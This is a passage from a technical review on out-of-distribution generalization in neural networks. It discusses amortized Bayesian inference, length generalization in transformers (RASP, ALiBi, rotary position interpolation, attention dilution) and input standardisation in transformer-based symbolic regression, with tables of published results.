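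Observations of 2 are not very extreme, since about 3% of simulated datasets lie at least as far from the centre. However, those datasets are scattered in every direction across ten dimensions, and few would have all ten values near 2. The network therefore failed at the sparse edge of its training data, before it reached values that the simulations would almost never produce. The correct formula, half the observed value, is the same for all observed values.

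#### Moving the check into training

Mishra and colleagues also propose a remedy. If a posterior is correct, prior times likelihood divided by posterior density is the same for all parameter values. Computing this ratio for a real dataset does not require the true parameters, and if the ratio varies, the network's posterior is wrong. They added this variation, computed on 32 extra observations centred on 3, to the training loss. The resulting network was accurate well beyond 3, even though it still produces the posterior in one pass, with no check at test time.

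This result counts against the strongest form of the third explanation, because a one-pass predictor can be right outside its simulated range if training compares its answers with the assumed model. But the extra observations came from outside that range, so the remedy also widens the range covered in training. The benefit largely disappeared when the extra observations came from the same region as the simulations.

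The evidence from real data is more mixed. Mishra and colleagues modelled yearly changes in air passenger traffic from 15 European countries to the United States, and compared the networks with Stan, a program that runs MCMC separately for each country. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between each network's posterior for β and Stan's. β describes how one year's change depends on the previous one, and the Wasserstein distance is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

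| Training | Distance from Stan for β |
|---|---|
| Simulations only | 0.161 |
| With the check on 4 countries | 0.070 |
| With the check on 8 countries | 0.054 |
| With the check on all 15 countries | 0.009 |

The prior for β has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so 0.161 is a large error. Some of it may be due to the small training set, again 1,024 simulations. The check helps most when it covers all 15 countries, but these are also the test data, so the method is then close to fitting each problem in advance. The improvement carries over partly to new countries. When the check covered four countries, the distance for the size of the noise barely changed, from 0.304 to 0.282.

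#### Using the slow method only where needed

In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) combine the two approaches by sending difficult datasets to slower methods. In one test, they inferred the three parameters of a distribution of extreme values from 65 observations. They generated 1,000 test datasets from a prior twice as wide as the training prior.

| Step | Datasets accepted | Seconds per accepted dataset |
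|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 523 of 1,000 | 0.4, including training |
| Reweighting the network's samples | 357 of 477 | 0.1 |
| MCMC, starting from the network's samples | 87 of 120 | 7 |

The first step accepts the network's answer if the dataset resembles the training data. The threshold would reject about 50 of 1,000 datasets like those in training, and here it rejected 477. The second step weights each parameter sample by its prior times its likelihood, divided by the density the network gives it, so samples that fit the observed data poorly count for less. If a few samples carry almost all the weight, the method discards the result and runs MCMC.

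Three-quarters of the rejected datasets (357) needed only the reweighting. The network had already placed enough samples in the right region, and they only had to be scored on the actual data. For the other 120 datasets, its samples were too far off for this to work, just as a list of candidate formulas is useless if it doesn't contain a good one. Some of the 357 may have been acceptable from the start, since the first step measures how unusual a dataset is, not whether the answer is correct. But the rejected answers were clearly worse on average than the accepted ones.

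The whole procedure took 15 minutes, while running MCMC on every dataset would have taken an estimated 85 minutes. Even with MCMC as the fallback, 33 datasets still had no accepted answer at the end. On three other problems, where most of the data was familiar, the combined method was 15 to 120 times as fast as MCMC alone.

The fitting can also come before the network's pass. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts the numbers that summarise each observed dataset, so that contaminated observations have less influence on the result.

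### Checking a route

In routing problems, the check is just as easy but gives less information. The best-known example is the travelling salesperson problem, where the goal is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. A network trained on maps of 100 cities can produce a tour of 1,000 cities in one pass. A local search then makes small changes, such as removing two links and reconnecting the tour differently, and keeps only those that shorten the tour. It measures the length on the actual map, so the test works equally well for 100 cities and 1,000.

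A formula with zero error on exact data cannot fit any better, but the length of a tour does not show whether a shorter tour exists. Local search guarantees a tour at least as good as the first guess, though it could still be far from the best. *A First Guess Is Rarely the Final Answer* (2026) presents a local search that learns which changes to try on larger routing problems. Its proposals again depend on training, even if the measurement of length does not.

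### Refining an answer over several passes

Mittal and colleagues propose iterative amortised inference, which lies between one-pass prediction and search. A network starts from a learned initial answer, takes a batch of up to 100 examples, and returns an improved answer. It then repeats the process with another batch, starting from the improved answer. The answer can be a set of coefficients or a prediction for one query. If it is a set of coefficients, the network can also receive the gradient of the loss, which indicates how to change the coefficients to fit the batch better.

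The table shows the error on linear functions with 100 coefficients. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 100.

| What the network refines | What it receives | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | Examples | 16.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Coefficients | Gradients | 51.3 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Prediction for the query | Examples | 14.8 | 6.2 | 4.7 |

The last row is the closest to the regression transformers discussed earlier, and with one step it is ordinary in-context learning. More steps improve the results in every row, but each step also adds new data. One batch of at most 100 noisy examples is barely enough to determine 100 coefficients, while ten batches can contain 1,000 examples. Much of the gain may come from the extra data rather than from correcting earlier mistakes. This isn't a flaw for Mittal and colleagues' purpose, since they designed the method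 mainly to handle larger datasets.

Refining predictions also helped on unfamiliar problems, but much less than on familiar ones. One network that refines its predictions was trained to classify handwritten digits from examples. On new digit problems, its error fell from 24.9% to 9.7% when it took ten steps instead of one. On pictures of clothing, which it had not seen in training, the error fell from 31.9% to 24.2%.

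In another test, the network had to work out the order in which variables influence each other. Ten steps gave no clear benefit when the test data came from different kinds of graph, noise and function parameters than the training data. For linear relationships among 20 variables, the error was 0.64 after one step and 0.66 after ten. For nonlinear relationships, it fell from 0.51 to 0.33 after five steps and then rose to 0.61. Each of these tests used only six causal models, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

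Repeated passes do not provide the guarantee of a search because the update rule is learned in training. Gradients carry information about the fit to the current problem, but the network learned how to respond to them on other problems, and no step rejects an answer that has become worse. A simple accept-or-reject test on the problem's own points would at least keep the fit to those points from getting worse.

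Fitting each problem from scratch can work poorly when time is short. On the same linear functions, Mittal and colleagues ran Adam, a widely used general-purpose optimiser, from random coefficients. After 100 steps, which took about 0.4 seconds, its error was still 112, worse than always predicting zero. The one-step network reached about 16 in 0.05 seconds. Adam's error would have kept falling with more steps, whereas the one-step network's prediction was already final.

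## Fourth explanation: the training range did not determine the rule

Data from an interval never fully determine a function beyond it. For example, the line y = x and a version capped to stay between -1 and 1 agree for every x between -1 and 1, so no data from that interval can distinguish them. At x = 3, the line gives 3 and the capped version gives 1.

The fourth explanation is that pre-training leaves the same kind of choice open. Many procedures fit the training problems, but some of them fail outside the interval, and training may produce one of those. For example, the rule that cuts off exact answers at ±2 has zero training error on straight lines, just like least squares. Outside the training range, its errors are large and close to those of Naim and colleagues' transformer.

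Under the fourth explanation, a model can succeed where it had no training examples, provided that the data rule out the wrong procedures or that training happens to favour the right one. If the only problem were that the training data covered too little, we would expect the model to fail there. Transformers do sometimes succeed far outside their training range, and the clearest cases involve sequence length.

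### Two gaps in what the data determine

Information can be missing in two places. There is a context gap if the example points of the new problem do not determine the function. For example, two points fit one straight line but infinitely many parabolas, so no method can be sure of the answer if parabolas are possible. There is a training gap if the pre-training problems do not determine the procedure that turns a context into a prediction. Adding example points to the prompt can close a context gap but not a training gap, because it does not change the weights the model has already learned.

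Noiseless polynomial regression has no context gap. A polynomial of degree at most n is determined by its values at n + 1 different inputs, because the difference between two such polynomials with the same values would be a non-zero polynomial of degree at most n with n + 1 zeros, which is impossible. Naim and colleagues' prompts contained enough exact points, so if missing information explains the transformer's failure, that information must have been missing from training.

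The transformer also had to learn from training which functions were possible. Every training problem was a straight line with coefficients between -1 and 1, so the data supported two rules equally well, one allowing any straight line and one allowing only lines with coefficients in that range. If the points in a prompt come from a line with a slope of 5, no line allowed by the narrower rule fits them, and training did not favor any particular way of handling that case.

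A context gap is also unlikely to be the main cause in symbolic regression, because the search program PySR recovered almost as many formulas from points outside the transformers' training domains as from points inside them.

It is hard to say exactly when real-valued training data are enough to determine the rule, because even a short interval contains infinitely many possible inputs. The question is easier for sequences of symbols, because there are only finitely many strings up to a given length, and researchers can ask whether all of them together rule out every wrong procedure.

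### Which rules extend to longer sequences

The layers of a transformer work on any number of items, so one set of weights defines an answer for sequences of every length. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, suggested that its way of encoding positions might extend to sequences longer than those in training. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) found in *Train Short, Test Long* that it barely did. They trained a language model on passages of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). Its predictions improved with up to 20 extra tokens and began to get worse after about 50.

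Their alternative, ALiBi, drops the position codes and subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. In a model with eight heads, the penalty per token ranges from 1/2 in one head to 1/256 in another. At 1/2, a token 20 positions back loses 10 points of score, which divides its weight by about 22,000, so that head uses only the last few tokens however long the text is. A 1.3-billion-parameter ALiBi model trained on 1,024-token passages predicted 2,048-token passages as well as a standard model trained at that length. But most words in ordinary text are predictable from those just before them, so good predictions on long passages don't show that a model can apply a rule to a whole sequence.

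Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, used tasks with a definite rule. In one, the prompt gives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the model must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, a transformer produced sequences of 100 almost perfectly. The individual numbers in training ranged from 0 to 155, so only the length was new.

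Other tasks did not extend in this way, including ordinary addition and parity, which asks whether a string contains an even number of a given symbol. To explain the difference, the study uses RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to extend a task to longer inputs under three conditions:

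- **Realisability:** a single transformer can represent the correct rule at every length.
- **Simplicity:** the rule has a program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP.
- **Diversity:** no shorter program fits the training data but gives different answers elsewhere.

The diversity condition concerns gaps in the training data. If the count in every training example were exactly four numbers long, a program that always stopped after four would fit the data without checking the end point. The conjecture also assumes that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits, so the data need to rule out only the wrong programs that are shorter than the right one.

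Zhou and colleagues also rewrote parity and addition so that short programs could solve them, by changing the input format and letting the model write intermediate steps. Transformers then generalized to longer inputs on these tasks. This experiment is better evidence than the original pattern of successes and failures because it changes the suspected cause. However, failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists.

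### How long the training sequences must be

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved part of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They use C-RASP, a more precisely defined language that can count positions, add and subtract the counts, and compare them. A C-RASP program can check whether a string has more a's than b's with a single comparison, but no C-RASP program can compute parity.

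The theorem is about an idealised learner, which does the following for each length n:

1. It considers transformers with room for n symbols.
2. It keeps those that answer correctly on every possible input of length up to n/2.
3. It chooses one that is as simple as possible, or very nearly so. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the strength of attention between distant positions.

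If the rule has a C-RASP program, there is a finite length N₀ such that, for every n above N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n. This holds because the preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many algorithms to consider, and each wrong one fails at some finite length. Once the training inputs are longer than all of those lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

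Real training is very different. Even a two-letter alphabet has more than 10^15 strings of 50 symbols, and a real model sees a tiny fraction of them. The model also doesn't explicitly minimise this measure of simplicity. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) likewise describes such guarantees as holding under an idealised learning model.

The theory still predicted the results of ordinary training well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from 17 regular languages (sets of strings defined by simple patterns) and tested them on strings of 101 to 150 symbols. The models succeeded on the 13 languages with a C-RASP program and failed on the four without one. The test was slightly favourable because the researchers chose the training settings partly by how well the models did on strings of up to 100 symbols.

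An earlier study found that LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time, did well on all 17 languages. Similar data can therefore lead one architecture to the right rule and another to a wrong one. Whether a training gap causes failure depends on which solutions are simple for the network, so this explanation overlaps with the one about limits built into the transformer. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) links the two by noting that transformers can represent rules outside C-RASP but need more parameters or larger weights as the inputs get longer. Training that favors simple solutions is then likely to produce one that works only at the training lengths.

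#### A bound from simulating long inputs

The theorem of Huang and colleagues does not say how large N₀ is. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derived an upper bound for some simple cases. Let f be the correct rule and g the rule the model learned. The bound assumes that both are one-layer transformers with no maximum input length and that:

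- their position codes repeat every Δ positions;
- any further adjustment of attention by position applies only to the most recent positions, up to a distance τ, and depends only on distance;
- the computation rounds values of size 2^(-p) or less to zero.

Then there is a length

N = O(max{2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε²})

such that if f and g differ by at most ε on every input of length up to N, they differ by at most a constant multiple of ε on every input of any length. L measures the size of the weights, |Σ| is the number of different symbols, and γ is the smallest non-zero gap between the highest attention score and another one. The O hides constant factors.

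The proof replaces a long input x with a short input z that has nearly the same effect:

1. The model multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. A position whose score is γ below the highest therefore gets at most N^(-γ) times the top weight. Once N reaches 2^(p/γ), this is no more than 2^(-p) and rounds to zero, so the model averages equally over the top-scoring positions.
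2. The average depends only on the proportions of the different symbols at those positions. A short string can approximately reproduce them. For instance, if 30% of a million symbols are a's, a string of ten symbols with three a's gives the same average.
3. The two rules agree on z because it is short enough to be in the training range. So f(x) ≈ f(z) ≈ g(z) ≈ g(x).

The resulting length, N, can be very large. With p = 16 and γ = 0.5, the first term is 2^32, or about 4.3 billion symbols. Doubling Δ multiplies the second term by 128. A length of N is always sufficient, but Izzo and colleagues point out that the equal averaging can start at much shorter lengths. They also trained small transformers on tasks of this kind. The error levelled off as the test inputs got longer, and it levelled off at a lower value when the training sequences were longer. In the regression models, by contrast, the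 error keeps rising as the coefficients grow.

#### When the required data are out of reach

Izzo and colleagues also bound the length for some two-layer transformers. For two-layer C-RASP programs in general, however, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute from a program's size a training length that is always sufficient. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which mathematicians have proved impossible. The two results are compatible because Izzo and colleagues restrict the transformers further and require only approximate agreement. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, Yang and colleagues found that a length exponential in the size of the program is enough, and that some programs need it.

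These are worst cases, and real tasks can have much lower thresholds. Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Nogueira and colleagues in which models trained on 15-digit addition could not add 20-digit numbers, whether the models had 50 million or 3 billion parameters. Models trained on 30-digit addition could add 60-digit numbers.

The number of examples matters as well as their length. Parity restricted to strings with at most k a's has a C-RASP program for every k, so the theory predicts that transformers should eventually learn it. In experiments, they fail even at k = 50. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) suggest that the models had too little data. They prove that a number of examples exponential in k is enough for parity, while a number polynomial in k is enough for checking whether a string contains more than k a's.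 These bounds fit the experiments but do not fully explain them, because an upper bound does not show that parity needs that many examples.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) combines the two requirements. One of its tasks is to decide whether a string contains every letter of an alphabet. If the alphabet has 15 letters, the answer is "no" for every string shorter than 15, so a model that always answers "no" fits any number of such examples. Only about 3 in a million random strings of length 15 contain the whole alphabet, compared with about 60% of random strings of length 50.

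For the same total amount of text, a model can therefore learn more from a few long strings than from many short ones. Henry and colleagues confirmed this pattern on three families of tasks, testing at five times the training length and keeping only models with perfect training accuracy. Their theory leaves out positional encodings, and its constants are too large for it to give a useful threshold for a particular model.

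### Equal training scores, different behaviour outside

If several rules fit the training data, two models trained in the same way could learn different ones. They would score about the same inside the training range but differ outside it.

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, which provides the loop that RASP lacks. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) proposed this design for tasks such as addition and parity. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained such models on inputs shorter than 20 and tested them on lengths from 20 to 60, with 32 training runs for binary addition and 18 for each other task. Among runs with similar accuracy in the training range, some failed almost immediately outside it, while others kept working on much longer inputs.

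The table compares two ways of setting the number of loops. The model either runs as many loops as the input has symbols (or digits, for addition) or learns when to stop. "Best loop count" uses the right answer to pick the number of loops for each test example, so it measures whether the model ever reaches the answer. "Own loop count" is the accuracy a user would get. A prediction counts as correct only if the whole output is correct.

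| Task | Number of loops | Best loop count | Own loop count | Standard deviation between runs (best count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | Input length | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points |
| Binary addition | Learned | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points |
| Nested brackets | Input length | 66.6% | 34.2% | 33.3 points |
| Nested brackets | Learned | 97.5% | 93.2% | 3.6 points |
| Listing distinct symbols | Input length | 78.5% | 64.5% | 17.5 points |
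| Listing distinct symbols | Learned | 82.8% | 77.5% | 3.3 points |
| Copying | Input length | 68.7% | 43.8% | 13.2 points |
| Copying | Learned | 43.2% | 41.3% | 2.7 points |

Kuo and colleagues attribute the instability to training data in which the number of loops always equals the input length. A model trained this way can learn a computation that gives the right answer after exactly that many loops and a wrong answer after one more. Varying the number of loops in training rules out some of these computations and makes the runs more alike, but the copying results show that it doesn't guarantee that every run learns the right one.

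These models use no position codes, so unfamiliar codes cannot have caused their failures. Runs with the same schedule used the same architecture, so the large differences between them also count against any explanation based only on architecture.

#### Help from a related task

Data from another task can also narrow the choice of rules. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on short inputs for a main task and longer inputs for related tasks.

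| Main task | Longest input | Related tasks | Longest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits reversed | 16 digits | Adding without carrying; marking the carries | 32 digits |
| Copying a string | 16 characters | Finding what followed a given piece of text | 32 characters |
| Reversing a string and switching its case | 16 characters | Reversing; switching case | 32 characters |
| Tracing a search through a maze | 32 nodes | Finding the shortest path | 64 nodes |

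Models trained only on the main task failed on inputs longer than those in training. When they were also trained on the related tasks, the best runs handled main-task inputs about as long as those in the longer tasks, although no training example of the main task was that long. If a model uses one procedure for both kinds of addition, that procedure has to work at 32 digits. Cai and colleagues found that transfer was associated with the tasks using the same attention heads, which supports the idea of a shared procedure.

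Control experiments showed that getting the model used to long inputs was not enough on its own. Replacing the extra tasks with an unrelated one, copying the first number, did not extend addition to longer inputs, and reversing strings did not extend copying.

The effect was unreliable, with clear differences among the five runs of each experiment. It was strongest when the related tasks' inputs were between half and twice as long as those of the main task. Only related tasks with longer inputs than the main task test whether a model goes beyond its training length, so in practice this means an extension to about double. General pre-training also helped. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned successive pre-training checkpoints of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, on reversed addition and mazes, and the later checkpoints handled longer inputs on both tasks.

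### Positions that never occurred in training

Many language models mark positions with rotary encoding, which treats the numbers in each attention head as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with position. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* (2024) gives the standard formula. At position m, pair i turns by m·θᵢ radians, where

θᵢ = 10000^(-2i/d)

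and d is the size of the head. With d = 128, there are 64 pairs, numbered from 0 to 63. The fastest turns by 1 radian, or about 57°, per token and completes a full circle every six or seven tokens. The slowest turns by 10000^(-126/128), or about 0.000115 radians, per token.

Suppose a model trains on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Its slowest pair turns by only about 27° over the sequence. Over 32,768 tokens it turns by about 217°, so most of the angles it reaches did not occur in training. Of the 64 pairs, 18 do not complete a full circle within 4,096 tokens, and all 18 reach new angles in longer text.

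The attention score between two tokens depends on the difference between their angles. If the two tokens' values in the slowest pair point the same way before rotation, that pair contributes to the score in proportion to the cosine of the difference. As the difference grows from 0° to 27°, the cosine falls only from 1 to 0.89, so the contribution is almost constant during training. At 217° the cosine is -0.80, so the pair lowers a score that it would have raised in training. Weights that work well when the cosine is nearly constant may not work when its sign changes, because training never tested them there.

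Position interpolation avoids the new angles by squeezing the positions together. According to *YaRN* (2023), the method replaces position m with mL/L′, where L is the training length and L′ the new length. In the example, this divides every position by eight, so token 32,768 gets the angles that token 4,096 had before. This makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart, because the fastest pair now turns by only 7° between them instead of 57°.

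The model therefore needs some further training, but not much. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) extended the context windows of Meta's LLaMA models to as many as 32,768 tokens within 1,000 training steps. They also proved an upper bound on the interpolated attention scores that is about 600 times smaller than the one for unmodified positions.

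Later methods treat the fast and slow pairs differently. YaRN leaves the fast pairs unchanged, since they already covered every angle in training, and fully interpolates the slow ones. The survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) lists Llama 3.1 among the models that adopted YaRN, and describes another method, LongRoPE, that reached a context length of 2 million tokens after training at 256,000. These results show that unfamiliar positions caused much of these models' trouble with long text. But each method works by making long inputs resemble shorter ones, so the results don't show that a model has learned a rule for every length.

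### Attention spread over more tokens

Longer inputs also spread attention over more positions, the opposite of the problem in which a few positions take almost all the weight. A score lead of 10 guarantees a position 99.6% of the attention among 81 positions, but only 40% among 32,768 and 2% among a million. A lead that is large enough at the training length can therefore be too small at a longer one, and short training sequences do not show which leads will be too small.

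One remedy is to make the lead grow with the length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers multiplying the scores by a constant times log n. If this turns a lead of 2 into 2·log n, the competitors' combined weight falls to about 1/n of the leader's instead of growing. The paper also considers shortlisting documents first, so that fewer tokens compete. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) recommends replacing softmax with entmax, which can give irrelevant positions a weight of exactly zero.

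In practice, many extra tokens get such low scores that they hardly matter. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked the model for the code. When the rest of the text was neutral filler, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, stayed between 96% and 100% from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler was replaced with statements of the same form.

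Liu attributes the fall to competition for attention, and the attention left on the correct statement predicted errors much better than length did. But the filler was drawn at random from 51 nouns, so some filler statements gave a different code for the same river. Every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one conflicting code, and texts of 32,768 tokens contained about 50 on average. Nothing in the prompt marked the intended code, so the question no longer had a single right answer. No model could reliably close this context gap. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens with no conflicting code, the five models tested were right at least 97% of the time.

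To separate position from content, Liu also hid the filler from the model's attention but kept the position numbers, so the model processed a short text with a large jump in the numbering. At 32,000 tokens, this lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points, although the same filler did not lower it when visible. The position numbers were all within the model's context window, and only the jump was unusual. The regression models failed in a similar way, on familiar numbers in an unfamiliar arrangement.

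#### Whether large models still have the problem

Liu's results are some of the most careful evidence from 2026, but the models tested have at most 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best current ones. The results show that length alone need not harm the retrieval of a single fact, even in a small model. Other tasks are more sensitive. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 59% to 36%, while ordinary filler lowered it by less than two percentage points.

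Liu cites a study by Hong and colleagues that found that accuracy declined as inputs got longer in 18 frontier models. That study changed the content along with the length, so part of the decline may come from distracting or conflicting text rather than from length itself.

### From sequence lengths to number ranges

The results on length suggest that a training range can be wide enough for a model to learn a rule that works beyond it. No similar result has appeared for the size of numbers in polynomial regression. When Naim and colleagues widened the training interval, the models still failed, but farther out.

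The realisability condition is one possible explanation. A single transformer can represent the counting rule at every length, but a transformer with a final normalisation layer cannot return arbitrarily large numbers. It therefore cannot represent least squares over the whole number line, and no amount of data from a bounded interval would let it learn the exact rule. It can represent a rule that works over a moderately wider interval, as the models with wider training intervals showed, but narrow training data do not favour that rule over one that works only within the narrow interval.

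Training the same regression model many times would test this more directly. If the training data fit several procedures, the runs should produce similar predictions inside the interval but may produce different ones outside it, as the looped transformers did. If all the runs fail in the same way, the architecture or the training method must consistently lead to the same wrong procedure. Naim and colleagues averaged their main results over five sets of test problems rather than over repeated training runs, so their results don't show which of these happens.

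## Does rescaling inputs into the familiar interval solve the problem?

If a model fails only because the numbers are unfamiliar, there is a cheap remedy: rescale each new problem so that its inputs look like those in training. Position interpolation does something similar for language models when it squeezes the positions of a long text into the trained range. For numerical inputs the usual method is standardisation, which subtracts the mean m of the inputs and divides by their standard deviation s:

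z = (x - m)/s

Standardising the inputs gives them a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, wherever the original points came from. E2E, the transformer of Kamienny and colleagues, is trained on standardised inputs, so it learns to produce formulas in z = (x - m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the original points. For a new problem, the procedure standardises the points, runs the model, and substitutes (x - m)/s for z in the resulting formula. According to Kamienny and colleagues, this makes the model "insensitive to the scale of the input points".

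They also note that the scale of the inputs reappears in the constants of the formula. Rescaling therefore moves the unfamiliar part of the problem from the inputs into the formula. They expect the model to build constants outside its training range by multiplying smaller ones together. Whether rescaling helps depends on the function.

### How rescaling changes the formula

Evenly spread points between 50 and 60 have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of about 2.89, so x = 2.89z + 55. Substituting this into x² gives

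x² = (2.89z + 55)² ≈ 8.3z² + 318z + 3,025

Points between -5 and 5 have the same standard deviation but a mean of 0, so x² is 8.3z². In both cases z runs from about -1.7 to 1.7. The table shows other examples.

| Function | Inputs | Function after standardising the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| x² | -5 to 5 | 8.3z² |
| (x - 55)² | 50 to 60 | 8.3z² |
| x² | 50 to 60 | 8.3z² + 318z + 3,025 |
| sin(x) | -5 to 5 | sin(2.89z) |
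| sin(x) | 50 to 60 | sin(2.89z + 55) |
| sin(x) | -50 to 50 | sin(28.9z) |

Standardisation works perfectly for the first two rows because the second problem is the first one moved 55 units to the right, so the two are identical after rescaling. Similarly, converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the units but not the shape of the curve.

The third row is a different stretch of the original curve. Between 50 and 60, the linear term ranges over about 1,100 units and the squared term over only 25, so the model is given an almost straight line instead of a parabola. The sine also changes, because 55 radians is eight full turns plus 4.73 radians, which makes sin(2.89z + 55) almost exactly an upside-down cosine. A wider interval raises the sine's frequency instead, as in the last row.

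Rounding can make the change of shape worse. E2E encodes every number to four significant digits. If x² is sampled between x = 500 and x = 510, the outputs are around 255,000 and get rounded to the nearest 100. Over that range the curve bends away from a straight line by only 25 units, so rounding removes most of the bend before the data reaches the network. A search program that uses the unrounded values can still detect it.

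### The same model with and without standardisation

Voigt and colleagues trained two versions of their own transformer, identical except that only one standardises its inputs. They tested both on SRBench with data points arranged in three ways: spread evenly, drawn from a normal distribution, or grouped in clusters of various shapes. The table gives the recovery rates.

| Data points | Inputs | Whole domain | Smaller box inside it | Outside |
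|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Raw | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Even | Standardised | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Normal | Raw | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Normal | Standardised | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Clustered | Raw | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Clustered | Standardised | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

With evenly spread points, the raw model recovers about 50 of the 144 formulas inside the training domain and about 13 outside it. The standardised model recovers about 33 in both cases. The pattern is similar for clustered points, but with normally distributed points the standardised model recovers about a third fewer formulas outside the domain than inside.

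Accuracy follows the same pattern. With evenly spread points, the R² of the raw model's formulas near the data falls from 0.53 inside the domain to 0.27 outside, while the standardised model's R² rises slightly, from 0.42 to 0.48.

Recovery inside the domain is probably lower because standardisation hides the original input values. In the pairs (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), each output is obviously the square of its input. Standardisation changes the inputs to -1.22, 0 and 1.22 but leaves the outputs the same. In terms of the standardised input z, the formula becomes 0.67z² + 3.27z + 4, which is still a perfect square but harder to recognise as one.

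Voigt and colleagues draw different conclusions from these experiments in their main text and supplement. In the main text, they say that fixes like standardisation are "not a solution" and that the problem "is not one of numerical range". In the supplement, they call standardisation "a crucial technique" for generalising outside the domain, though not a complete one. In the main text, they argue mostly from E2E, which differs from the other models in several ways besides standardisation. The controlled comparison is better evidence, and it supports the narrower claim that standardisation removes most of the drop caused by leaving the training range but lowers recovery inside that range in most cases. Outside the range, the standardised model does better than the raw one but falls well short of the search program PySR, which recovers 40% of the formulas there.

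The standardised model may mainly recover formulas whose shape changes little, and miss the more sensitive ones even inside the domain. The steady recovery rate therefore doesn't prove that the model can handle changed shapes.

#### Moving further away

The experiment with shells around the training box gives a similar result. The raw model's recovery rate collapsed in the first shell. The standardised model's recovery rate was modest and declined gradually out to 90 units, while its R² stayed about the same.

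This test may be easier than it looks because the shells surround the origin, so points spread over a whole shell have a mean close to zero. Standardisation then has to correct only for their larger scale, and x² remains a constant multiple of z².

In a separate test on y = x² that did move the points to one side, the standardised model outperformed the raw one, but only for small shifts. The algebra suggests that this is because the linear term soon dominates. After a shift of one full interval width, from [-10, 10] to [10, 30], the function becomes 33z² + 231z + 400, where z is the standardised input.

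The standardised model was also more fragile than the raw one when Voigt and colleagues bunched the points towards one end of the interval. Every input stays within the interval and every point still lies on the same parabola, but bunching changes the mean and standard deviation. With moderate bunching, a model that would normally receive points from 33z² receives points from about 17z² + 38z + 21 instead. Standardisation therefore protects against some input changes but makes the model more sensitive to others.

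The standardised model also failed on stretched inputs. This is harder to explain, because stretching leaves z unchanged and only multiplies the outputs of x² by a constant, and the model seemed to handle larger scales in the shell test. The size of the stretches is also unclear, because the published formula would turn every input into zero at the setting labelled as unperturbed.

### Formulas the standardised model still recovers

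The standardised model recovered some formulas both inside and outside the domain and others only inside, and Voigt and colleagues give examples of each. It recovered no formula only outside the domain.

| Recovered inside and outside | Recovered only inside |
|---|---|
| x₀x₁x₃/x₂ | -x₀x₁·cos(x₂) |
| x₀x₁²/2 | x₀x₁x₂·sin(x₃) |
| x₀/(4πx₁²) | -sin(x₀) + 0.5·sin(x₀ - x₁) |
| √(x₀x₁/x₂) | 1/(x₂/x₁ + 1/x₀) |
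| -x₀x₁ - x₁² + 2x₁ | x₂/(1 - x₁/x₀) |

The left column mostly contains products, quotients and powers, while the right column contains sines, cosines and more complicated fractions. Voigt and colleagues suggest that the model has learned particular shapes in the standardised space. Shifting and stretching a quadratic gives another quadratic, but doing the same to a sine changes its frequency and phase.

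The case for rescaling is even stronger for the first four formulas on the left if the mean is close to zero, because multiplying one of their variables by a constant only multiplies the formula by a constant. For example, if x₀ = s₀z₀ and x₁ = s₁z₁, then x₀x₁²/2 becomes s₀s₁² times z₀z₁²/2. Constant factors don't count in the recovery test, so the model can return the same formula it would have returned inside the domain.

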